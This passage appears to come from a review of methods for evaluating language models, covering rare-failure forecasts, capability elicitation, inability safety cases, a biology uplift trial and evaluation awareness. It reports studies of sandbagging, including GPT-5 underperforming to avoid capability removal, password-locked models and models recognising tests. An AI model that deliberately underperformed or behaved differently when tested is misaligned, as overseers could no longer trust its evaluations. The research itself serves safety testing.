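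*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two assumptions that the extrapolation depends on. The first is that the top of the plot stays straight far beyond the test data. If scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, the forecast is too low. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose only one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to do something it should refuse. A million-prompt test has about a 1% chance of including one, but users who send ten billion prompts will send around a hundred of them. Near misses on ordinary prompts may carry no information about these rare prompts.

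Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. This is more worrying than Jones and colleagues' 34%, because the prompts came from real people and every error was an underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the forecast line, which only someone able to retrain the model can do.

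Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only prompts and answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, and search small variations of them for even more extreme results. They then estimate the probability of the final result by multiplying the probabilities from each stage. If two stages each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the next set passes the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers.

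But the prompts are strings of tokens that a formula picks from another model's vocabulary. Changing that other model changes the estimated probability. Eshra and colleagues say their figures can be used to compare models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Predicting which answers are right

An outsider who doesn't have the solution may also want to know whether a particular answer is correct. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) get a useful signal by asking the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recording the probability of "yes" for each. They then train a linear formula to predict correctness from these probabilities, using answers that someone has already marked.

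The formula's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On school maths problems the formula scored 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. On programming contests it scored 0.68 and 0.79. Asking the models how confident they were in their maths answers gave 0.45 and 0.55, both close to guessing. On maths, the pattern across many replies therefore predicted which answers were right better than the models' stated confidence did.

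The formula also worked on models and questions it had not been trained on. A formula trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter version. If a provider hides token probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking each follow-up question repeatedly and counting the replies. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

An AUROC of 0.77 is good enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but nearly a quarter of the compared pairs are still ranked in the wrong order. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the overall success rate. The models are old by 2026 standards, and the results don't show whether newer models' replies are equally informative.

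### Test prompts and real use

More samples reduce random error, but they don't correct the error that comes from using test prompts that differ from what users type. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of answers to a set of difficult test prompts and in 0.1% of answers to real users. A million answers to the test prompts would give an estimate of 5% with a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points, but that estimate would be fifty times too high for real users.

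*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to avoid this problem. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. The share of replies in which the new model misbehaves is the forecast of how often it will do so after release. Because the prompts come from real conversations, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in practice.

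Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they caused trouble in the past were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

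The simulation did less well against the simple guess that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, beating it in only 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and the real software.

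Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style wording and requests for a file called "solution.py" were enough for it to recognise a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a larger test only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

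A sample of real conversations can still miss very rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show what happens when a new model has tools its predecessor lacked, because nobody had yet asked for the things those tools make possible.

Outsiders rarely have access to such conversations, which is why a sample of ChatGPT logs became a point of dispute in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The best public substitute that Williams and colleagues tried was WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

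## Drawing out abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

Real conversations show how often a model does something when few users are trying hard to get it, so they are weak evidence about its best performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which has several correct replies, including "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that gives the second reply gets no marks on an arithmetic test, although it may be able to add. A model can also lose marks because it refuses, it runs out of tokens, or the tester's software deletes its notes.

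Elicitation is the effort to remove obstacles that keep a model from showing its abilities. For safety testing, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score that a motivated wrongdoer could probably reach through prompting, further training or more computation. Davidson and colleagues argued for the same idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). In 2024, Glazunov and Brand raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times by using tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

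### Better prompts and worked examples

Anyone with black-box access can improve a prompt, usually for little more than the price of extra tokens. The tester can ask the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) or put a few solved examples before the question. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared a benchmark suite's fixed prompts with versions restructured by software. Scores rose by 6% on average, and the ranking of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. Chain-of-thought prompting was the most cost-effective method, and more elaborate automatic tuning added little. Today's reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so chain-of-thought prompting probably helps them less.

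Elicitation methods are hard to judge when nobody knows how much ability a model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning was the most effective method, worked examples did reasonably well, and altering the models' activations was ineffective. This ranking is only a rough guide, because an ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may not behave like one that a model merely fails to show.

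### Tools and harnesses

A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that passes it information, runs its commands and manages its memory. Building one requires only black-box access, but it takes engineering time, and long runs can be expensive.

A harness can also make a model look worse. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 visual puzzles in a simple loop but only 18 in a more elaborate harness that it had not learned to operate. A harness that helps one model may also hurt another. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested harnesses that AI models had written. When GLM 5.3 did the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's harness scored 0.435 and a rival's scored 0.094. When MiniMax M3 did them, GPT-6.1 Sol's harness scored lower than the rival's, 0.072 against 0.366. Each of these four scores comes from only five tasks, and a software defect spoiled two of the GLM runs.

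The developer's own harness does not always give the best results either. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that it had no average advantage over a neutral one on private coding tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness was 9 percentage points behind on tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems, although Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data. A tester should therefore try several harnesses, use practice tasks to pick one, and measure it on fresh tasks, because some of the apparent gain on the practice tasks will be luck.

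### More attempts and more computation

Letting a model work for longer also needs only black-box access, and the tester pays by the token. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much this matters. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced its older parts with a summary. The models could submit many answers, and a task counted as solved if any was correct.

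| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

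The two large gains have error margins nearly as big as the gains, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. The other gains may be small because the usual budget was already enough, or because this simple harness used the extra tokens poorly.

Results also depend on how the tester divides the budget among attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 41.7% of questions on average, while ten shorter attempts sharing the same budget solved 60.6% at least once. On FrontierMath, however, the three newest models did better with one long attempt.

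Models do much better on hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person, in hours, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. A task that would take a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody saw any model complete it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens.

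Each of these runs is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the success rate is still rising when the tester stops, the final score is only a lower bound.

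### Removing refusals and fine-tuning

Suppose a test counts refusals as errors, and a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and gets 45 of the other 60 right. It scores 45%, but a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, would score 75% if it answered the refused questions with the same accuracy as the rest. The gain depends on how often the released version refuses, so there is no typical figure. With a closed model, only the developer can supply the helpful-only version. Using it takes the tester little work, but the developer has to prepare and protect a more dangerous model.

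Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a training service that the provider runs, but it can be very cheap. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) improved a small model's reasoning performance by more than 20% for about $9, including testing. The resulting model solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME competition problems on its first attempt.

The change to the network can also be tiny. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. Training on written-out solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

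### One benchmark, very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on which levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got three very different scores on the 25 public games, with the same weights each time:

- It scored 13.3% with the official harness.
- It scored 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two general settings.
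- It scored 100% with *Tycho*, a harness that outside researchers had built for this benchmark.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first jump. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised old material, which tripled the score and cut output tokens to a sixth.

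*Tycho* (2026) reports that the run with the perfect score cost $4,880. That score warrants more caution because the games were public. Anyone building a harness could study them, and in principle a harness could get full marks by replaying a person's recorded moves. The result proves that the model and this harness can complete the games together, but it doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

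GPT-6 Astra provides a cleaner comparison, because its evaluators used 55 games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other adds OpenAI's memory features. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, where the run cost $26,098. With the memory features, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at maximum effort, where the run cost $17,332. A tester who saw only the 17.5% would have badly underestimated the model, and a bigger budget would not necessarily have revealed the mistake.

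Which score best represents Astra's capability depends on how the score will be used. Someone comparing companies' models under identical conditions should use Astra's 62.7%, alongside the 81.2% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored with the same harness. A business that will run Astra with OpenAI's memory features should expect something closer to 98.6%. A safety assessor also needs the higher figure, and should treat 62.7% as only a lower bound, because a wrongdoer with access to the model could turn on the same features.

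### When the help supplies the ability

Too much help causes the opposite error, in which the tester credits the model with an ability that came from somewhere else. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts general-purpose settings as fair if nobody developed them for the benchmark, every API customer can use them, and testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet these conditions, but *Tycho* does not.

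Feedback is a less obvious kind of help. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. Users who don't know the answer can't give that feedback, but programmers often can by running the code, so this kind of help is more realistic on a coding test.

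Training raises the harder question of whether it drew out an ability or taught one. As a control, *Continual-ARC* gave untrained Qwen the same expert guidance that the training contained. This raised the number of new puzzles it solved from 13–26 out of 100 to 22–33, partly making up for its trouble with the harness. After training on the guidance, Qwen solved 47–52. That is also well above the 31 it solved in the simple loop, so some of the gain must have come from getting better at the puzzles, not just from learning to operate the harness.

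Another check is to ask the original model the same question many times. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits an ability if the original model could already produce the behaviour within a practical budget, and creates one if it extends what the model can reach. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If training of this kind reaches its optimum, then for any two answers:

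new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward difference of 5β multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 148. A good answer that originally appeared 1% of the time would then appear about 60% of the time, while one that appeared once in a billion attempts would still appear only about once in seven million. A large jump in score can therefore come entirely from answers the model was already giving occasionally.

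Li and Liu accept that the boundary between eliciting an ability and adding a new one depends on the budget. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 10 billion attempts. Training that made every step reliable would look like a new ability to anyone who had tested only the whole task, even though testing the steps separately would have suggested elicitation.

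Donoway and colleagues measure how much the model had to learn. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), compares the model's error on each training example, before it has trained on that example, with the finished model's average error on new ones:

EDL = sum over training examples of (error before training on it − final average error)

The error is the surprisal of the right answer, this time in base-2 logarithms, so a 50% guess adds 1 bit and a right answer given with certainty adds 0 bits. Suppose two models both start by guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions. The first learns the rule from one example and is always right from then on, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second keeps guessing for 1,000 examples before it learns the rule, so its EDL is 1,000 bits. The two models have the same scores as each other both before and after training, but the first evidently needed very little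 information to start applying the rule.

*Bits That Count* reports that, in experiments on several families of real models, drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example is sometimes enough to draw it out. Testers must score only the answer itself, because a model learns the required format quickly and that early gain can look like a hidden ability emerging.

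Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes are far too few to contain school maths, so most of what the model used must already have been in its weights. That might have been skill, or it might have been remembered answers, because GSM8K has been public since 2021.

Even if a safety assessor proves that fine-tuning taught a model an ability, the model may still be dangerous. If a wrongdoer could teach it the same thing for $9, the danger is much the same as if the ability had been there all along. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that elicitation can always be improved further and that nobody has settled how much effort is enough. Matching the resources of a plausible attacker is a sensible rule, but it requires guessing who the attackers are.

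### Untested abilities and gains after release

All these methods start from a task that somebody has chosen. Some early users of GPT-4's base version, the network before its training as a chat assistant, reported that it could identify who wrote an unsigned draft. These reports are anecdotal, but a benchmark of exam questions would never have revealed such an ability, and a chat model that has learned to avoid speculation might decline to guess. Open-ended use by people with varied interests is one of the few ways to find such abilities, which testers can then measure properly.

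A test can also be too easy to show how far a known ability extends. The AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks, for example, would take a person up to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens.

A model's score can keep rising after release because it depends on more than the weights. Somebody may write a better harness, find a better prompt or, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, discover that a setting was wrong. Falling prices have a similar effect because more people can afford large budgets. In July 2026 a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games cost $4,880 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, *Tycho* had reached the same score with the newer GPT-6.2 Sol for about $31. Testers need to date their results and repeat the elicitation when methods improve, especially for models with public weights,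 because the developer cannot recall them.

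## What a failed test says about inability

A model will fail some tasks no matter how hard a tester works at elicitation. Its developer may then want to conclude that the model cannot do them and is therefore safe to release. That conclusion usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation also use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an advanced model, based on an inability argument, which holds that the system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it attempts to.

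### The argument and its premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give templates for such arguments. The templates differ in detail, but both depend on roughly four premises:

1. The test tasks are no harder than the real ones, so a model that fails the test would also fail in reality.
2. The tester came close to the best performance that anyone can currently get from the model.
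3. The model was not underperforming on purpose.
4. Nothing that people add to the model later will change the result.

If all four premises are true, the model cannot do the harmful task, but if any one is false, the model might fail the test and still be dangerous. The tester can't learn which is the case from the failed test, so each premise needs its own evidence.

Goemans and colleagues work through an example from hacking. A developer claims that a model cannot raise someone with no technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. As evidence, the developer sets exercises in which the model must find a string hidden in a computer system, and shows that its scores stay below an apprentice's. Their template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

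### Test tasks and real tasks

Nobody can safely test whether a model can attack a power station, so testers substitute a proxy task. Failing the proxy is evidence that the model can't do the real task only if the real task requires the same ability. To assess whether a model could survive on the internet by earning money, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether it can open an account on an online job marketplace by itself. A model that can't do that seems unlikely to run a business, but the failed test would be weak evidence if a human accomplice could open the account for it.

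Goemans and colleagues' remedy is to find the easiest harmful scenarios and test those. A model that can't help a beginner with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one. This works for conventional attacks, which experts can list from experience. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release and take the system offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Testers under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that the model does badly on, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the choice.

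The tester also needs to know what people can do without the model, because a score of 20% on hacking exercises is hard to interpret until someone has measured beginners and apprentices on the same exercises. In experiments where volunteers use the model, it will look less useful than it is if the volunteers are less determined than a real attacker.

### Elicitation and later improvements

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether better elicitation was possible. Their example is the hacking benchmark on which Glazunov and Brand raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for exploiting a common type of memory flaw from 5% to 71% when it was allowed one attempt, and to 100% when it was allowed several.

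Barnett and Thiergart concede, however, that to assess misuse, a tester only has to find what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. A developer with a helpful-only version, the ability to fine-tune and plenty of computing power can probably get more out of the model than an amateur who has only the public product. Outdoing a government is much harder. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The concession also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

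Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains shrink and no known method would predictably add much. But a score that has levelled off under known methods is weak evidence about what a method nobody has invented yet could achieve. Testers usually allow for this with a margin of safety. If danger begins at 60% on some test and the model scores 3%, its score would have to rise twentyfold to reach that threshold, but GPT-4 Turbo made exactly that improvement. Clymer and colleagues recommend a better margin, which comes from testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't find a simple flaw when told which file contains it is far from being able to break into a power station.

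Models can also change after the test. Users may fine-tune them, and some systems may learn from their conversations. If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the claim of inability has to remain true whatever anyone builds later.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came unusually close to testing the real task. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little lab experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Their tasks followed the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants were given goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked.

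Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and 76 people to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

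The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the completion rate to about 17%.

Which effects the trial rules out depends on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +6 points from the standard error formula. That rules out the 21.6-point gain in the original plan. But the plan also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.15, and the trial does not rule out a multiple of that size.

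AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The main measure happens to have the same upper limit. These results suggest that AI probably helped a little, and that it is unlikely to have multiplied success by much more than two and a half on average.

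The trial is weaker evidence about the most that those models could contribute. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined person could also study at home for longer than eight weeks, which the rules did not allow. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real wrongdoer would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models are now well over a year old. The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not give untrained novices a large average boost within eight weeks, but not the broader claim that those models could not help anyone make a virus.

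### Deliberate underperformance

All of this assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Sandbagging could arise in several ways. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge could merely hide it. A model could also underperform because it reasons that a high score would interfere with its goal.

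Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an example of that kind of reasoning. In tests Apollo constructed, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals Apollo wrote into the model's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved, so these tests don't show how often it would underperform this way in ordinary use.

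There is good evidence that newer models can underperform in evaluations without being detected, but little evidence that they do so unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this when OpenAI pushes it to evade monitoring. Anthropic reports finding no instances when it monitored the internal use of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

When a monitor finds no cases in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate, assuming the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(s × n). A monitor that catches one case in ten makes the bound ten times higher, and one that catches nothing provides no bound.

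*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well testers can catch models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at their real ability, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, to make them look suspicious. A second team then tried to identify the underperforming models.

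In the first round, the testers had 160 hours between them and could not train the models. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that one of the two underperformers was the only model fit for release. Changing the prompt raised the honest models' scores about as much as the underperformers'. The testers also examined the models' activations, which pointed to the underperformer they had missed, but they didn't trust that evidence enough to use it.

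In the second round, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. They trained each model they had time for on one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. This brought out the full ability of the underperformer they had missed. But they ran out of time and withdrew their correct judgement that the other underperformer was holding back, so they judged only two models correctly, when tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average.

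Taylor and colleagues later trained that other model, which was failing only hacking tasks on purpose, on one correct answer to such a task. Its score rose by 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. Training also added 10 points to the science score of a model that was not failing on purpose. A large gain from training is therefore weak evidence that a model had been hiding ability.

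For an inability claim, though, the tester only needs the score after training. A model that improves has shown a higher ability, whether or not it was hiding that ability before. Training on the test task is therefore much more useful for measuring ability than its record at catching dishonest models suggests.

Training a model to reveal a hidden ability has limits. Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five in an easier practice game, and a model that hides an ability for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one with a password. When a model underperformed on only one kind of task, training it on other kinds did not reliably help. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers need correct answers to train on, and nobody has those for an attack that humans have not yet invented. Clymer and colleagues note that a model might be able to do a task by a method very different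 from the one in the examples. Testers who can't train the model are in a worse position still. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can underperform selectively only if it has some cue for when to do so, and models are getting better at recognising tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AISI asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who searched only for unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

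The trend varies. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did and that, judging by its internal activity, it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

Other researchers disagree about how large those effects are, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. In another study, training a model on documents about how evaluations work made it score as safer, even though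 it never mentioned being tested.

Most of this evidence concerns propensity, meaning whether a model behaves well during a test. It is much weaker evidence that models deliberately get answers wrong. People often try harder when they know they are sitting an exam, and a model's awareness of a test could also raise its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for any written reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Only oversight gaming would invalidate a claim of inability. A tester can look for it by setting the same problems once as an exam and once as part of realistic work. If the scores match, awareness of the exam format probably isn't lowering them, although they could also match if the model recognized both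 versions as tests and underperformed on both.

### When repeated failure is enough

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves inability, but each failure is still evidence. Its weight depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If the test would reveal the ability half the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 11%. If the test would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 1.2%.

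Failing several different tests can be as strong evidence of inability as failing one excellent test. Suppose two tests would each reveal the ability 80% of the time and miss it for unrelated reasons. Failing both lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 1%. If both tests miss it for the same reason, the second failure adds no evidence, and the probability stays at nearly 5%, where the first failure left it. Running a hundred more exam questions through the same harness is therefore much less informative than fine-tuning the model, giving it to an expert or trying an easier version of the task.

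Physicists faced a similar problem when people feared that the RHIC particle collider could cause a global catastrophe. They pointed out that similar collisions in nature had not caused one, and calculated an upper bound on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that such a bound depends on theoretical assumptions, and recommends using worst-case ones. It also allows that theory and observation together might be reassuring enough even if neither is alone. For a language model, the worst-case assumption is that it is hiding its abilities. Under that assumption, failures under ordinary prompting are weak evidence of inability, and failures that persist after training on correct answers are much stronger evidence.

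An inability claim is strong enough to act on when the model also fails much easier versions of the task, training on correct answers doesn't help, and the testers have better access and more skill than the people the claim is about. The developer should also be able to withdraw the model if someone finds a better way to get it to do the task. Inability claims about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would meet this standard for almost any catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, because a system that could do half of all economically valuable mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The argument has already stopped working for hacking with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical".

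How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability may be tolerable if the ability is writing spam, but it is far too high if the ability is helping someone start a pandemic. In that case, the developer needs either a much wider safety margin or safeguards that would work even if the model had the ability.

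## Mathematical limits of testing by outputs alone

Better elicitation and more tests give stronger evidence that a model cannot do something, but researchers have proved that no feasible amount of black-box testing can establish some claims. The proofs concern idealised models, most of them much simpler than a chatbot. Each proof describes two models, usually one sound and one flawed, that a tester could not tell apart. How much the proofs matter in practice depends on how likely a real model is to resemble the flawed one.

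### Average performance and correctness on every case

Wu and colleagues first consider a tester who wants to know a model's average error in each of many environments, such as a hospital, a law firm and a school. Each environment is a different mix of questions. If the environments have no questions in common, the tester has to sample each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap, one answer can count towards several.

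The method is importance sampling, as in the tests for rare failures. The tester draws questions from a common pool and weights the error on each question z by p(z)/q(z), where p(z) is how common the question is in the environment of interest and q(z) is how common it is in the pool. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and the noise depends on

χ² = average over the pool of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

Each environment has its own χ². Wu and colleagues choose the pool that makes the largest of them as small as possible, and call that value V. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

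(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of environments, ε is the error the tester will accept and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it in any environment.

Suppose there are ten types of question, and each environment uses five of them equally often. There could be 252 such environments, one for each way to choose five types from ten. If the pool contains all ten types in equal proportion, every weight is either 0 or 2, and V is 1. If the environments had no questions in common, V would be 251, and the formula would give 126 times as many tests.

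Wu and colleagues also prove that the amount of testing needed must grow with V, provided that no environment concentrates on questions that the pool almost never contains. The guarantee holds for any model, because random sampling gives a fair estimate of an average regardless of what produced the answers. However, it requires the tester to know how common each question is in each environment, which an outsider rarely does.

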